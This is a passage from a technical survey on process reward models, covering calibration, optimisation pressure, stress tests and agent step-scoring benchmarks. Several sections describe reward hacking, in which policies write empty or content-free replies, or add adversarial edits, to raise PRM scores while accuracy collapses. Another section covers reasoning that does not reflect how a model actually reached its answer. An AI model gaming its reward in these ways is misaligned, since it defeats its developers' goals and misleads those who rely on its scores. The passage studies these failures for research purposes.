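A PRM can also learn to output a probability together with a measure of how far to trust it. BetaPRM, by Li and colleagues, represents its estimate as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. The PRM outputs the curve's mean μ, which is the usual score, and its *concentration* κ. The standard deviation is

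√( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

For a score of 0.6, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.22, so the score is compatible with a wide range of success rates. A concentration of 49 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, which makes the range much narrower.

The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each prefix. BetaPRM is trained to maximize the probability of these counts under its distribution. That probability accounts for the randomness of drawing 16 continuations, so chance variation in the counts should not by itself lower the concentration. Park and colleagues' quantiles don't separate this sampling noise from uncertainty about the success probability in this way.

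Li and colleagues add a penalty equal to the product of a small constant, the concentration, and the gap between the score and the observed success rate. Even if the true success probability is 0.5 and the score matches it exactly, the success rate in 16 continuations would typically differ from the score by about 0.1. The penalty therefore lowers the concentration even when the score is correct, so the reliability estimate may be too cautious.

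In tests on four sets of problems, many of them with images, BetaPRM chose among 16 solutions per problem. Its average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than an ordinary PRM's, depending on the underlying model. It detected wrong steps about as well as the ordinary PRM.

Li and colleagues also used the reliability estimates to save computation. Their method first samples four solutions and stops if the leading solution's pessimistic score is higher than every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise it goes back to a weak or uncertain step in a rival solution and samples new continuations from there. Compared with always sampling 16 solutions, the method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

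The learned concentration contributed to this result. When Li and colleagues replaced it with an uncertainty estimate computed from an ordinary PRM's score alone, accuracy fell on all four problem sets. However, they report neither ECE nor Brier score, so their results don't show whether BetaPRM's scores match actual success rates.

### Separating two sources of error

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tested this and found that BetaPRM was slightly *less* well calibrated than an ordinary PRM. Their own model, BayesianPRM, starts by dividing a score's error into two parts:

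score − value under the current policy = (score − value under the training policy) + (value under the training policy − value under the current policy)

The training policy is the model that wrote the continuations used to label the PRM's training data. In the running example, a stronger model recovers from the false claim 70% of the time and a weaker one 10% of the time. If a PRM trained on the stronger model's continuations scores the claim at 0.65, its total error for the weaker model is +0.55. This is the sum of the PRM's error for its own training policy (−0.05) and the difference between the two models' recovery rates (+0.60). A larger training set could reduce the PRM's error for its training policy, but not the error from switching models.

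BayesianPRM makes several predictions for each prefix and takes their weighted average. A small network sets the weights after learning from separate data which predictions tend to be reliable for which prefixes. BayesianPRM then multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the prediction and β is a constant, so lower predictions count for more. With equal initial weights and β = 0.2, predictions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would average 0.58 instead of 0.70.

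The second adjustment is meant to correct for a weaker policy, but it uses no information about that policy. It lowers the score only when the predictions disagree. If every prediction is 0.7, the adjusted score is still 0.7, whether the current policy succeeds 70% of the time or 10%. If the current policy is stronger than the training policy, lowering the score may make it less accurate.

Qiao and colleagues tested the PRMs on prefixes from four sets of visual problems. A single model, InternVL3-8B, wrote the solutions and 16 continuations from each prefix. Accuracy is the share of right answers when the PRM chose among 16 solutions:

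| PRM | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Accuracy, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.257 | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.173 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM chose better solutions than the ordinary PRM, although it was less well calibrated. The comparison tests only BetaPRM's success probabilities, so its reliability estimates could still be informative. BayesianPRM did best on all three measures, but its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.186, so its scores are still far from dependable as probabilities.

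### A decision model from FuturixAI

Agnihotri and Kapoor study a model built by their own company, FuturixAI, which answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. To score a solution, they ask whether its final answer is correct. They put the question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the results so that a preference for the first option cancels out. They then adjust the probability p with

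σ( a × log( p / (1 − p) ) + b )

where σ is the logistic function. The constants a = 1.04 and b = −0.56 come from 1,024 labelled answers by four other language models. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

The researchers used these probabilities as rewards while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. Over the 25,600 answers it wrote during training, the ECE was 0.074. For comparison, they also used the original 27-billion-parameter model from which FuturixAI built its own. The original model's probabilities for the letters of the two options had an ECE of 0.141 after the same kind of adjustment. The two judges scored different sets of answers, from separate training runs, and both figures are for finished answers rather than steps.

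The calibration didn't hold on harder problems. In a run on 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On the full training set, the probabilities had been slightly too low. The two constants stayed fixed, so they couldn't correct errors in both directions. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the constants on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they haven't tested this.

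They also asked the model to find the first wrong step in 800 failed solutions. The policy then tried each problem again, four times from just before the chosen step and four times from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The chosen steps therefore reduced the chance of success on average, although four attempts from each point are far too few to establish this for any one solution.

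### Hidden states and stated confidence

A *probe* can estimate success with less compute. It is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a probe on the original 27-billion-parameter model's hidden states to predict whether finished answers were correct. Its Brier score was 0.198, better than the 0.217 for the probabilities of the option letters and the roughly 0.249 for always predicting the average success rate of 47%. A similar probe on FuturixAI's model did better still, at 0.177. Both probes read the states of a model judging a complete answer, so the results don't show how well a probe could predict success from a model's states halfway through its own solution.

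Asking a language model to state its confidence requires no training. But for partial solutions, the critics that Shan and colleagues only prompted were much less accurate than the one they also trained on the policy's results.

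## Do step scores hold up when a model is optimised against them?

A calibration test checks the scorer only on the text included in the test. Training a policy to raise its score shifts its writing towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including text the scorer overrates. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

Suppose training rewards a policy with a score r and penalises it for drifting from the original model. As *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes, the best policy for this objective writes each answer y with a probability proportional to

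π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π_ref is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy go further in pursuit of the score.

In an invented case, 30% of the original model's attempts score 0.8, and 80% of these are right. Another 69% score 0.1, and 10% of these are right. The last 1% contain no mathematics at all, but a flaw in the scorer gives them 1.0. The scorer's ECE is only 0.01, so it would pass a calibration test easily. The formula gives these results:

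| Training | Attempts scoring 0.8 | Attempts scoring 0.1 | Empty attempts, scoring 1.0 | Average score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.32 | 31% |
| β = 0.1 | 80% | 0.2% | 20% | 0.84 | 64% |
| β = 0.05 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 0.93 | 28% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.1% |

Accuracy doubles and then falls sharply, while the average score keeps rising. At β = 0.05, most attempts are worthless but have a perfect score, so anyone relying on the original calibration test would trust them most.

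Scoring errors that recur across problems are especially harmful. *Wrong the Same Way* studied training with imperfect answer checkers and found more reward hacking when the same exploit worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which suggests that a shared model learns an exploit on one prompt and uses it on others.

### Using a score as a reward or as a baseline

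*Math-Shepherd* used its PRM's step scores as rewards for PPO, as Zheng and colleagues describe. Using the scores as rewards changes the policy's training objective, whereas a critic that supplies only a baseline does not, even if its values are wrong.

In the running example, the policy follows the sound plan with either the correct overlap or the false one. Suppose a faulty scorer gives the false overlap 0.95:

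| Next step | Probability | True value | Faulty score | Advantage with the score as reward | Advantage with outcome reward and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overlap | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| False overlap | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.03 | −0.50 |

With the score as the reward, training makes the mistake more likely. The last column shows average advantages with λ = 1 and a baseline of 0.60, the plan's true value. An error in this baseline, as in any other, would not change the average gradient. A high critic value after the false overlap doesn't help the policy either, because training subtracts it from the reward for whatever comes next. This protection holds only at λ = 1.

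Many methods add PRM scores to an outcome reward instead of replacing it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on mathematics, code and logic with rules that check only the answer and its format. With these rewards, the first version of the model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 competition. The paper gives three reasons for not using a PRM:

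- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gives no figures for its failed attempts and cautions that they don't show the approach can't work. It was also wary of other learned rewards. For general requests, it used a model of human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

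### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the hacking on the usual practice of adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, gives a solution the score of its worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its score as credit, and later steps receive 0. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, so the running example might look like this:

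| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the count | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 2. Take multiples of 24 as the overlap | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3. Answer 36 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

If step scores are summed, adding two more planning steps at +0.6 each would raise the solution's total from 0 to 1.2, and stopping before the calculation would raise it to 1.8. If the solution is scored by its lowest step instead, extra planning doesn't help, but stopping early still does, because a solution that makes no claims has no bad step.

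Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM trained on PRM800K. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, training was stable for more than 200 steps. But at about step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

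The policy learned to write irrelevant or empty replies, such as "Thank you." The PRM scores each step from the text before it, so its scores couldn't reflect whether a solution would follow. Every run that used the PRM alone eventually led to reward hacking.

The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint of each run with the minimum, which leaves out any later collapse:

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
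|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| PRM only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| PRM, plus answers to a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the PRM alone, but the five scores it prints average 48.3%. Most of the combined method's lead comes from AMC23, a competition set where each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points. On the other four benchmarks, the three trained models are within a point of one another. The PRM more clearly improved speed. Runs that used it needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of training on answers alone.

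Including some known answers also kept training stable. According to the project's training log, *Logs of PURE*, known answers to all 8,000 problems stabilised even the version that summed step scores. It averaged 51.2%, while the version that used the minimum averaged 50.9% with the same number of answers. The choice between sum and minimum therefore seems to matter most when few answers are known.

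Checking solutions against known answers doesn't prevent every failure. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, and the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Updating the PRM during training

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that keeps training the PRM on the policy's latest answers. PRIME uses an implicit PRM, which needs only outcome labels, so each round of checked answers can train both the PRM and the policy.

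In each round, the policy generates four answers to each of 256 problems. A program checks the answers, and the system drops problems on which the policy's accuracy is too high or too low. The system then updates the PRM on the remaining answers and uses the updated PRM to reward every token. The policy's advantages combine these token rewards with the outcome reward, using a separate leave-one-out baseline for each.

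After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for RLOO with outcome rewards alone. It also reached the same training reward about 2.5 times as fast. The best PRM started as a copy of the policy's starting model and was updated throughout training. PRMs trained beforehand on extra solutions gave worse results, and Cui and colleagues conclude that updating the PRM during training is key to PRIME's success.

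PRIME always includes the outcome reward, so these results don't show whether its PRM would hold up under optimisation if it were the only reward. They also don't measure the accuracy of individual token rewards. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that implicit PRMs learn from complete answers but are used to score partial ones.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), by a different group, used PRIME as a baseline on a simulated shopping task. This is weaker support than repeating the comparison between updated and fixed PRMs would be. PRIME's published model averages 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, close to the 48.3% that Cheng and colleagues achieved from the same base model with answer rewards alone. The training set-ups differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the PRM's contribution.

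### Gating the PRM or training it with the policy

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. The model learns nothing from these groups under GRPO alone, and they are common on hard problems. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on MATH, 45.6% of prompts produced no correct answer at the start, and 39.9% still produced none after one pass through the data.

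For each step in these groups' answers, VeriGate adds up the PRM scores from that step to the end of the answer. It then normalises these totals within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. If the policy finds a phrase that raises every total in the group by the same amount, the advantages don't change. The paper reports average accuracy gains across six benchmarks of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

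The policy can still gain from anything that raises one answer's score relative to the others. If a three-step answer scores 0.8 at every step and a six-step answer scores 0.7 at every step, their first steps get totals of 2.4 and 4.2, so the longer answer gets more credit despite its lower scores. VeriGate also uses the PRM on the problems that are hardest for the policy, and in the paper's own tests, PRM scores matched correctness less well on harder problem sets.

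Training a judge and a policy together keeps the judge up to date, but it creates new ways to fail. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to compare solutions. If the comparisons include pairs of wrong solutions, the model may learn to write empty solutions because they are easy to judge.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is a reference answer rather than one the policy wrote. If the policy imitated the reference answers perfectly and both kinds were equally common, the best possible judge would give every answer 0.5. Such a score can guide training, but it isn't the probability that an answer is correct.

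A PRM that writes out its checks may be harder to exploit. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained with such a PRM as its reward averaged 41.1% on three mathematics benchmarks. The average was 38% for a policy trained on known answers and 34.0% for one trained with a PRM that judged steps directly. Two of the benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so solving about three more AIME problems would account for the lead over the policy trained on known answers.

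### How far reward and accuracy can diverge

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two sizes of Skywork's PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. They first changed either the wording or the logic of existing solutions. The table gives the average change in score for the two larger PRMs:

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
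| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers that no longer match the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| The wrong problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either PRM's scores, as should be the case, but the effect of broken logic was uneven. Qwen's score barely changed when the problem was missing, so it often depends on the solution alone. The paper's text describes Skywork as better than Qwen at detecting the wrong problem, although the averages suggest the opposite. Tiwari and colleagues call current PRMs fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers. That seems too strong, because Qwen's scores dropped sharply for mismatched numbers and unfounded assumptions.

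The researchers also searched for additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight new solutions, the best additions raised the smallest Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell.

Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With the smallest Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no error for the PRM to detect.

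To see what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved during training. Rewording lowered scores far more here than in the first test, though that test used the larger Skywork PRM. Style may affect a PRM's scores once a policy has learned to exploit it, even if it has little effect in ordinary text.

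The policy was too weak to solve most AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues used problems better suited to their policy, and accuracy rose before the collapse. But *Reward Under Attack*, VeriGate and Cheng and colleagues' study all found that PRM scores can rise without accuracy rising when the PRM is the only reward, and in two of these studies policies stopped solving problems altogether. The evidence for this failure is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one remedy, which comes mainly from the remedy's own developers.

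### What a stress test can certify

A developer might look for weaknesses in a PRM and fix them before using it. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. They sorted the edits into 25 categories by type and size and kept the most damaging one they found in each.

On 107 correct GSM8K solutions, 44 harmful edits raised the score when it was the average of the Qwen PRM's step scores, but only one did when it was the minimum. The largest increase in the average was 0.294. Adding high-scoring steps can raise the average but not the minimum. On harder MATH problems, 19 harmful edits still raised the minimum, though none by more than about 0.02.

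Testing and repairing most categories limits how common failures can be, but not how bad the worst one is. Fixing 96% of categories leaves at most 4% with a serious failure, but a failure there may be as bad as any found before. In a simulation with known weaknesses, the worst failure left after covering 96% of categories was still 62% as severe as the original worst.

A worst-case guarantee needs a limit on how different an untested edit can be from a tested one. Suppose every possible edit is within distance d of a tested edit, and moving one unit of distance changes the score gain by at most L. If no tested edit raises the score by more than a, no possible edit can raise it by more than

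a + L × d

Nobody knows L or d for natural language. With illustrative values, Shihab and Afrin got a limit of 0.48, which applied until they had checked all 25 categories. That is well above the largest increase their search had found, and they stress that even this figure isn't a guarantee.

They also repaired the PRM by training it further on the failures they had found. In a new search on 54 other problems, the number with a harmful edit fell from eight to between two and four, depending on the training run. The largest score increase fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The repaired PRM ranked solutions better, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities, with the Brier score worsening from 0.342 to as much as 0.385.

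### Reading a score after training

A step score is weaker evidence about a decision if developers trained the policy to raise that score. Searching for the highest-scoring steps has a similar effect, because it also favours steps the scorer overrates. The size of the effect varies. When FuturixAI's probabilities were used as rewards in one training run, they stayed fairly well calibrated but were too high on harder problems.

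A report on a model's decisions would therefore need a scorer that developers had not used in training, in search or to choose which version of the model to release. A model is not optimised against a PPO critic used only as a baseline, but the critic's step values are often inaccurate for other reasons.

Using a different PRM isn't enough if it has the same weaknesses. Shihab and Afrin found that every edit that fooled Qwen's PRM also raised the score from RLHFlow's PRM, and 93% of the edits that fooled RLHFlow's also fooled Qwen's. RLHFlow's scores rose only slightly, by at most 0.005 in its own tests, but the overlap shows that two PRMs can err in the same direction. A separate scorer would also need testing on the trained policy's own solutions, against known answers or human judgements, because its accuracy on older text may no longer apply.

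## Can any of these values be reported for a single decision?

A score helps an auditor judge a single decision, such as a model's choice of method for a calculation or a command it is about to run, only if the auditor can read the score and act on it without rerunning the model. Training and search can still work when individual scores are wrong, but the auditor is relying on just one. Park and colleagues list monitoring a model while it writes as one use for calibrated scores.

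### What the reader has to know

A figure such as 0.55 means little until the reader knows which event it predicts. The event might be that the step is correct, that the final answer is right, or that a program accepts the result. The reader also needs to know which policy generates the remaining steps, its sampling settings, and any length limit, because the value depends on all of these.

Whether a value of 0.55 is good depends on what it is compared with. It looks good if the policy began with a 0.25 chance of success, but poor if another available step would have reached 0.90. The comparison should include every option the reader actually has, including stopping the model or asking a colleague.

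Anyone reporting a value for a single decision should also give an error range and explain how they chose the decision. If a reviewer examines 100 steps that don't change the value and calculates a 95% interval for each estimated change, about five of the intervals will exclude zero by chance. Reporting only those five would make noise look like mistakes.

Finally, the reader needs to know what kinds of cases the number has been checked on. For example, with most models, the Qwen team's PRM was less well calibrated on harder problems.

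The table applies these requirements to four sources of a number:

| The reader needs | PRM score | PPO critic's value | GRPO or RLOO group average | Fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event | A correct step or a right final answer, depending on the labels | The final reward, less any penalties | The reward for an answer to the prompt | Any result that someone can check |
| The policy | Not an input | The policy at that point in training | The policy that wrote the group | The policy the developer chooses to run |
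| The options | One score for each option | One value for each option | None | One success rate for each option |
| The error range | Usually none | None | Follows from the size of the group | Follows from the number of continuations |
| The cases checked | Mostly mathematics | Mathematics, with poor results for single steps | Depends on the grading | Depends on the grading |

A PRM score is the easiest of the four values to get. BetaPRM and Park and colleagues' quantile method add an error range, but neither paper shows that its ranges contain the true value as often as they should.

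A PPO critic learns the value under one policy, but in tests its values were a poor guide to whether a step had helped. Developers also normally discard the critic after training. To report its values for a deployed model, a developer would have to keep the final critic and test it on that model's outputs.

Computing a group average requires several graded answers to the same prompt. These are available during training, but a deployed model usually answers once, and often nobody has graded the answer. The average is also a single value for the whole prompt, so it is the same for the sound plan and the false claim.

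Fresh continuations meet the most requirements. The developer can name the policy, choose the options and calculate the error range. The developer can also run the continuations in advance so the reader doesn't have to. An outside reviewer would need the full reasoning text and a way to restart the model from it.

### Two steps at 0.55 and 0.50

Suppose a model can take step A or step B, and continuations succeed 55% of the time after A and 50% after B. With n continuations of each, the standard error of the gap is

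√( (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / n ) = √( 0.4975 / n )

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. To know the gap within 0.05, the developer needs

n = 0.4975 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 765

or about 770 continuations of each step and 1,540 in all. If each continuation takes 2,000 tokens, the comparison costs about 3 million tokens.

Even then, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.10. If the true gap is 0.05, roughly half of such experiments will produce an interval that includes zero. Raising the chance of excluding zero to 80% requires about 1,560 continuations of each step. With eight of each, B would have the higher estimate about a third of the time.

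Large gaps take far fewer continuations to detect. After the sound plan in the running example, the policy succeeds 90% of the time with the correct overlap and 10% with the false one. Twenty continuations of each would estimate the gap at 0.80, give or take 0.19.

An accurate report on steps A and B might read: "On this problem, which has a known answer, we restarted the model 770 times from each step and let it finish alone with its usual settings. It reached the right answer in 55% of runs after A and 50% after B. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 10."

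The 55% is a success rate that the developer measured after the model chose A, so it can't be the model's reason for choosing A. It also isn't the model's confidence that A is right, because A could be a false statement that the model often corrects later. Writing "The model chose A because it was 55% sure that A was right" would therefore not be honest.

### Stakes and interventions

A success rate doesn't measure the consequences of failure. Suppose an agent could be asked to reformat a report or merge two customer databases, and has a 0.9 chance of success at each task. If failure would cost $10 for the report and $100,000 for the databases, the expected losses are $1 and $10,000.

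The developer can partly answer this objection by counting other events in the same continuations, such as deleted customer records, but rare harms are hard to rule out this way. If none of 770 continuations deletes a record, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that makes such a decision 1,000 times a day would delete records about four times a day.

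The success rate also assumes that the policy carries on alone. Suppose a person reads the false claim about multiples of 24 and has an 80% chance of noticing the mistake, after which the model succeeds 90% of the time. If the person misses it, the model succeeds 10% of the time. The overall chance is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74

The 0.10 is still useful, because someone deciding whether to step in wants to know what will happen if they don't. But if people step in whenever the number is low, nobody finds out whether the low numbers were right. To check them, the developer would have to let a random sample of low-scoring attempts continue, in a setting where failure does no harm.

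### Does the written step produce the decision?

A step score rates a piece of text, but readers may take it as a rating of how the model reached its decision. A model may settle on an answer early and then write steps that fit it, or reach the answer through computation that never appears in the text.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on final answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer or helps to produce it. The paper has a second model read the question and the reasoning and predict the answer. If the prediction fails, the reasoning may have left out something essential. A successful prediction shows that the reasoning is enough to reach the answer, but the first model may still have reached it another way.

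Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, measured how often a model's conclusion follows from its own steps. The task was to rate how far flaws in a medical trial might distort its results. The model answered a fixed series of questions and then rated the risk as low, moderate or high. A fixed rule converts the answers into a rating, so a program can work out which rating the model's steps imply.

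Three large general-purpose models gave the rating implied by their own steps in 36% to 51% of cases. Their prompt listed the questions but not the rule, which may explain some of the mismatches. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for both the steps and the final rating gave the implied rating in 80% of cases. But about 10% of all its ratings were right even though its steps implied a different one, so the written steps can't fully explain those ratings.

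A match wouldn't prove that the steps produced the rating either, because a model can choose a rating first and then write answers that lead to it.

This objection weakens explanations more than forecasts. A value describes what tends to happen when the policy continues from a piece of text, regardless of why the policy wrote that text. Comparing continuations with and without a step can show that the step influences later text, but not why the policy wrote the step.

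### When nobody can check the answer

Fresh continuations also need some way to tell good results from bad ones, and much advice and planning has no known right answer. A developer could have another model judge the results, but the number would then be the share of continuations that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a share s of good results and a share f of bad ones, a step with a true success rate of p gets

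p × s + (1 − p) × f

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, step B's measured rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and step A's rises from 0.55 to 0.585. B's rate is now off by 0.05, which is as large as the original gap between the steps that took 770 continuations of each to measure. More continuations won't correct this error. The gap also shrinks to 0.035, so detecting it takes about twice as many continuations. If the judge is also biased toward the style of the text that follows B, the order could reverse.

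Someone who has measured s and f against human decisions on similar cases can undo the distortion with

p = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

For B, this gives (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.50. Without those measurements, the report should include only the share of results the judge accepted, 55%.

### Actions that can't be replayed

For an agent, a step is an action such as a search, a click or a command. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that a model can often go back and fix a mathematical error, but an agent may already have sent a mistaken email or deleted an essential file.

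To run continuations from an action, the developer has to restore everything the agent was working with. A saved copy of a virtual machine restores its files, but a live website or a customer who has already replied has to be simulated, which adds an error that can't be estimated from the number of runs. At five minutes each, the 1,540 continuations for steps A and B would also take 128 hours of machine time.

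The timing of a score also matters more with agents. Someone deciding whether to allow an action needs the score before the agent acts, while someone investigating an incident can use what happened afterwards.

### How accurately can scorers judge one action?

Several benchmarks compare scorers with labels for single actions. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a scorer the history so far and two possible next actions, one right and one wrong. Its 984 cases come from four older sets of tool-use tasks. Fan and colleagues have a judge read a finished run and label each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. Their benchmark contains 1,000 runs and 8,509 human-labeled steps, on tasks that include research questions and customer service.

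*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses CUARewardBench, in which people marked important good and bad actions by agents operating desktop software. The table gives the share of correct judgements, with figures for a simple rule. In the test that involves choosing between two actions, the simple rule is to guess, which is right 50% of the time. In the other two tests, the rule is to approve everything, and the figures are estimates of how often that would be right.

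| Test | What the best scorer sees | Simple rule | GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 | Best scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRMBench | Events before the action | 50% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| AgentProcessBench | The whole run | About 63% | 70.1% to 74.8% | 81.6% |
| CUARewardBench | Later actions and screenshots as well | About 53% | 74.9% to 77.7% | 81.3% |

Only the first test resembles a decision about whether to let an agent act. In one of its cases, the task is to copy files into a backup folder. The wrong action gives the files' full paths to a copy command that accepts only files in the current folder, while the right action changes folder first. A reviewer who knew the user's request but not this restriction would probably approve the wrong action.

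The highest-scoring model on ToolPRMBench has 4 billion parameters and was trained on part of the benchmark. Its lead over GPT-5 comes entirely from one set of tasks, BFCL, where it scored 86.4% and GPT-5 scored 44.1%. On the other three sets, GPT-5 averaged 84.5% and the specialised model 76.0%. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored below chance on BFCL, although both had helped to verify the benchmark's labels. The BFCL labels, or the way the test presents the question, therefore need checking.

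Three PRMs made for mathematics scored between 50.8% and 52.8%, little better than guessing. Web-Shepherd, a scorer for web navigation that Zheng and colleagues include in their survey, scored 49.2%. The test uses tools other than web pages, so this result shows that Web-Shepherd's skill doesn't transfer to those tools, but it may still work on the web.

The best judge on AgentProcessBench, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first harmful step in only 65.8% of runs. A run with no errors counted as correct if the judge found none. Fan and colleagues found that judges approved too many steps and had particular trouble with neutral ones, whose usefulness may become clear only later. Two human annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, so some of the remaining disagreement comes from steps that people also find hard.

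The labels also depend on earlier events. After a mistake, every later step that relies on it counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated task. A reader told that a step was harmful would therefore need to know whether the step itself was wrong or only relied on an earlier mistake.

The final result of a run is a poor substitute for labels on its steps. Depending on the set of tasks, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were harmful, and 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were helpful. Averages over steps can also mislead. The weakest agent had a relatively high share of helpful steps because it stopped early on hard tasks, before making many more mistakes.

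Shang and colleagues' scorer takes later actions into account because the next screenshot usually shows whether a click worked, but whether the click served the right purpose may become clear only several actions later. The scorer divides a finished run into stretches of actions that share a goal, then rates each action and each stretch from 0 to 1. An action rated 0.8 in a stretch rated 0.6 receives 0.48. This score is the product of two ratings from a fixed table, not a probability.

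That scorer approved 87.8% of good actions and 26.1% of bad ones. GPT-5's results changed sharply with its instructions. With one set of instructions, it approved 92.3% of good actions and rejected 61.6% of bad ones. With another, it approved 64.8% of good actions and rejected 86.0% of bad ones. A reader would need to know both the model and its instructions before relying on a verdict.

These tests used judges from 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may do better. None of the tests used software repair tasks. Running a program can provide some outside evidence, and Zheng and colleagues describe a scorer, CodePRM, that gets its step labels partly from execution. *KARL*'s value model scored possible searches before its agent acted, but better final answers don't show that the scores were accurate probabilities.

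### Steps with a fixed rule behind them

A verdict on a single step is easier to defend when people outside the project have already settled what counts as right. Pronesti and colleagues chose their medical task for this reason. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has detailed guidance on judging a trial's risk of bias.

For bias in how a trial assigned its patients to groups, the model answers four questions. The rule goes through the answers in order and stops at the first one that settles the rating:

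| Question | Answer that settles the rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper report randomisation? | No | Moderate |
| Was the method random? | No | High |
| Could anyone predict the sequence? | Yes | Moderate |
| Is an imbalance between the groups likely? | Yes | High |
| None of these applies | – | Low |

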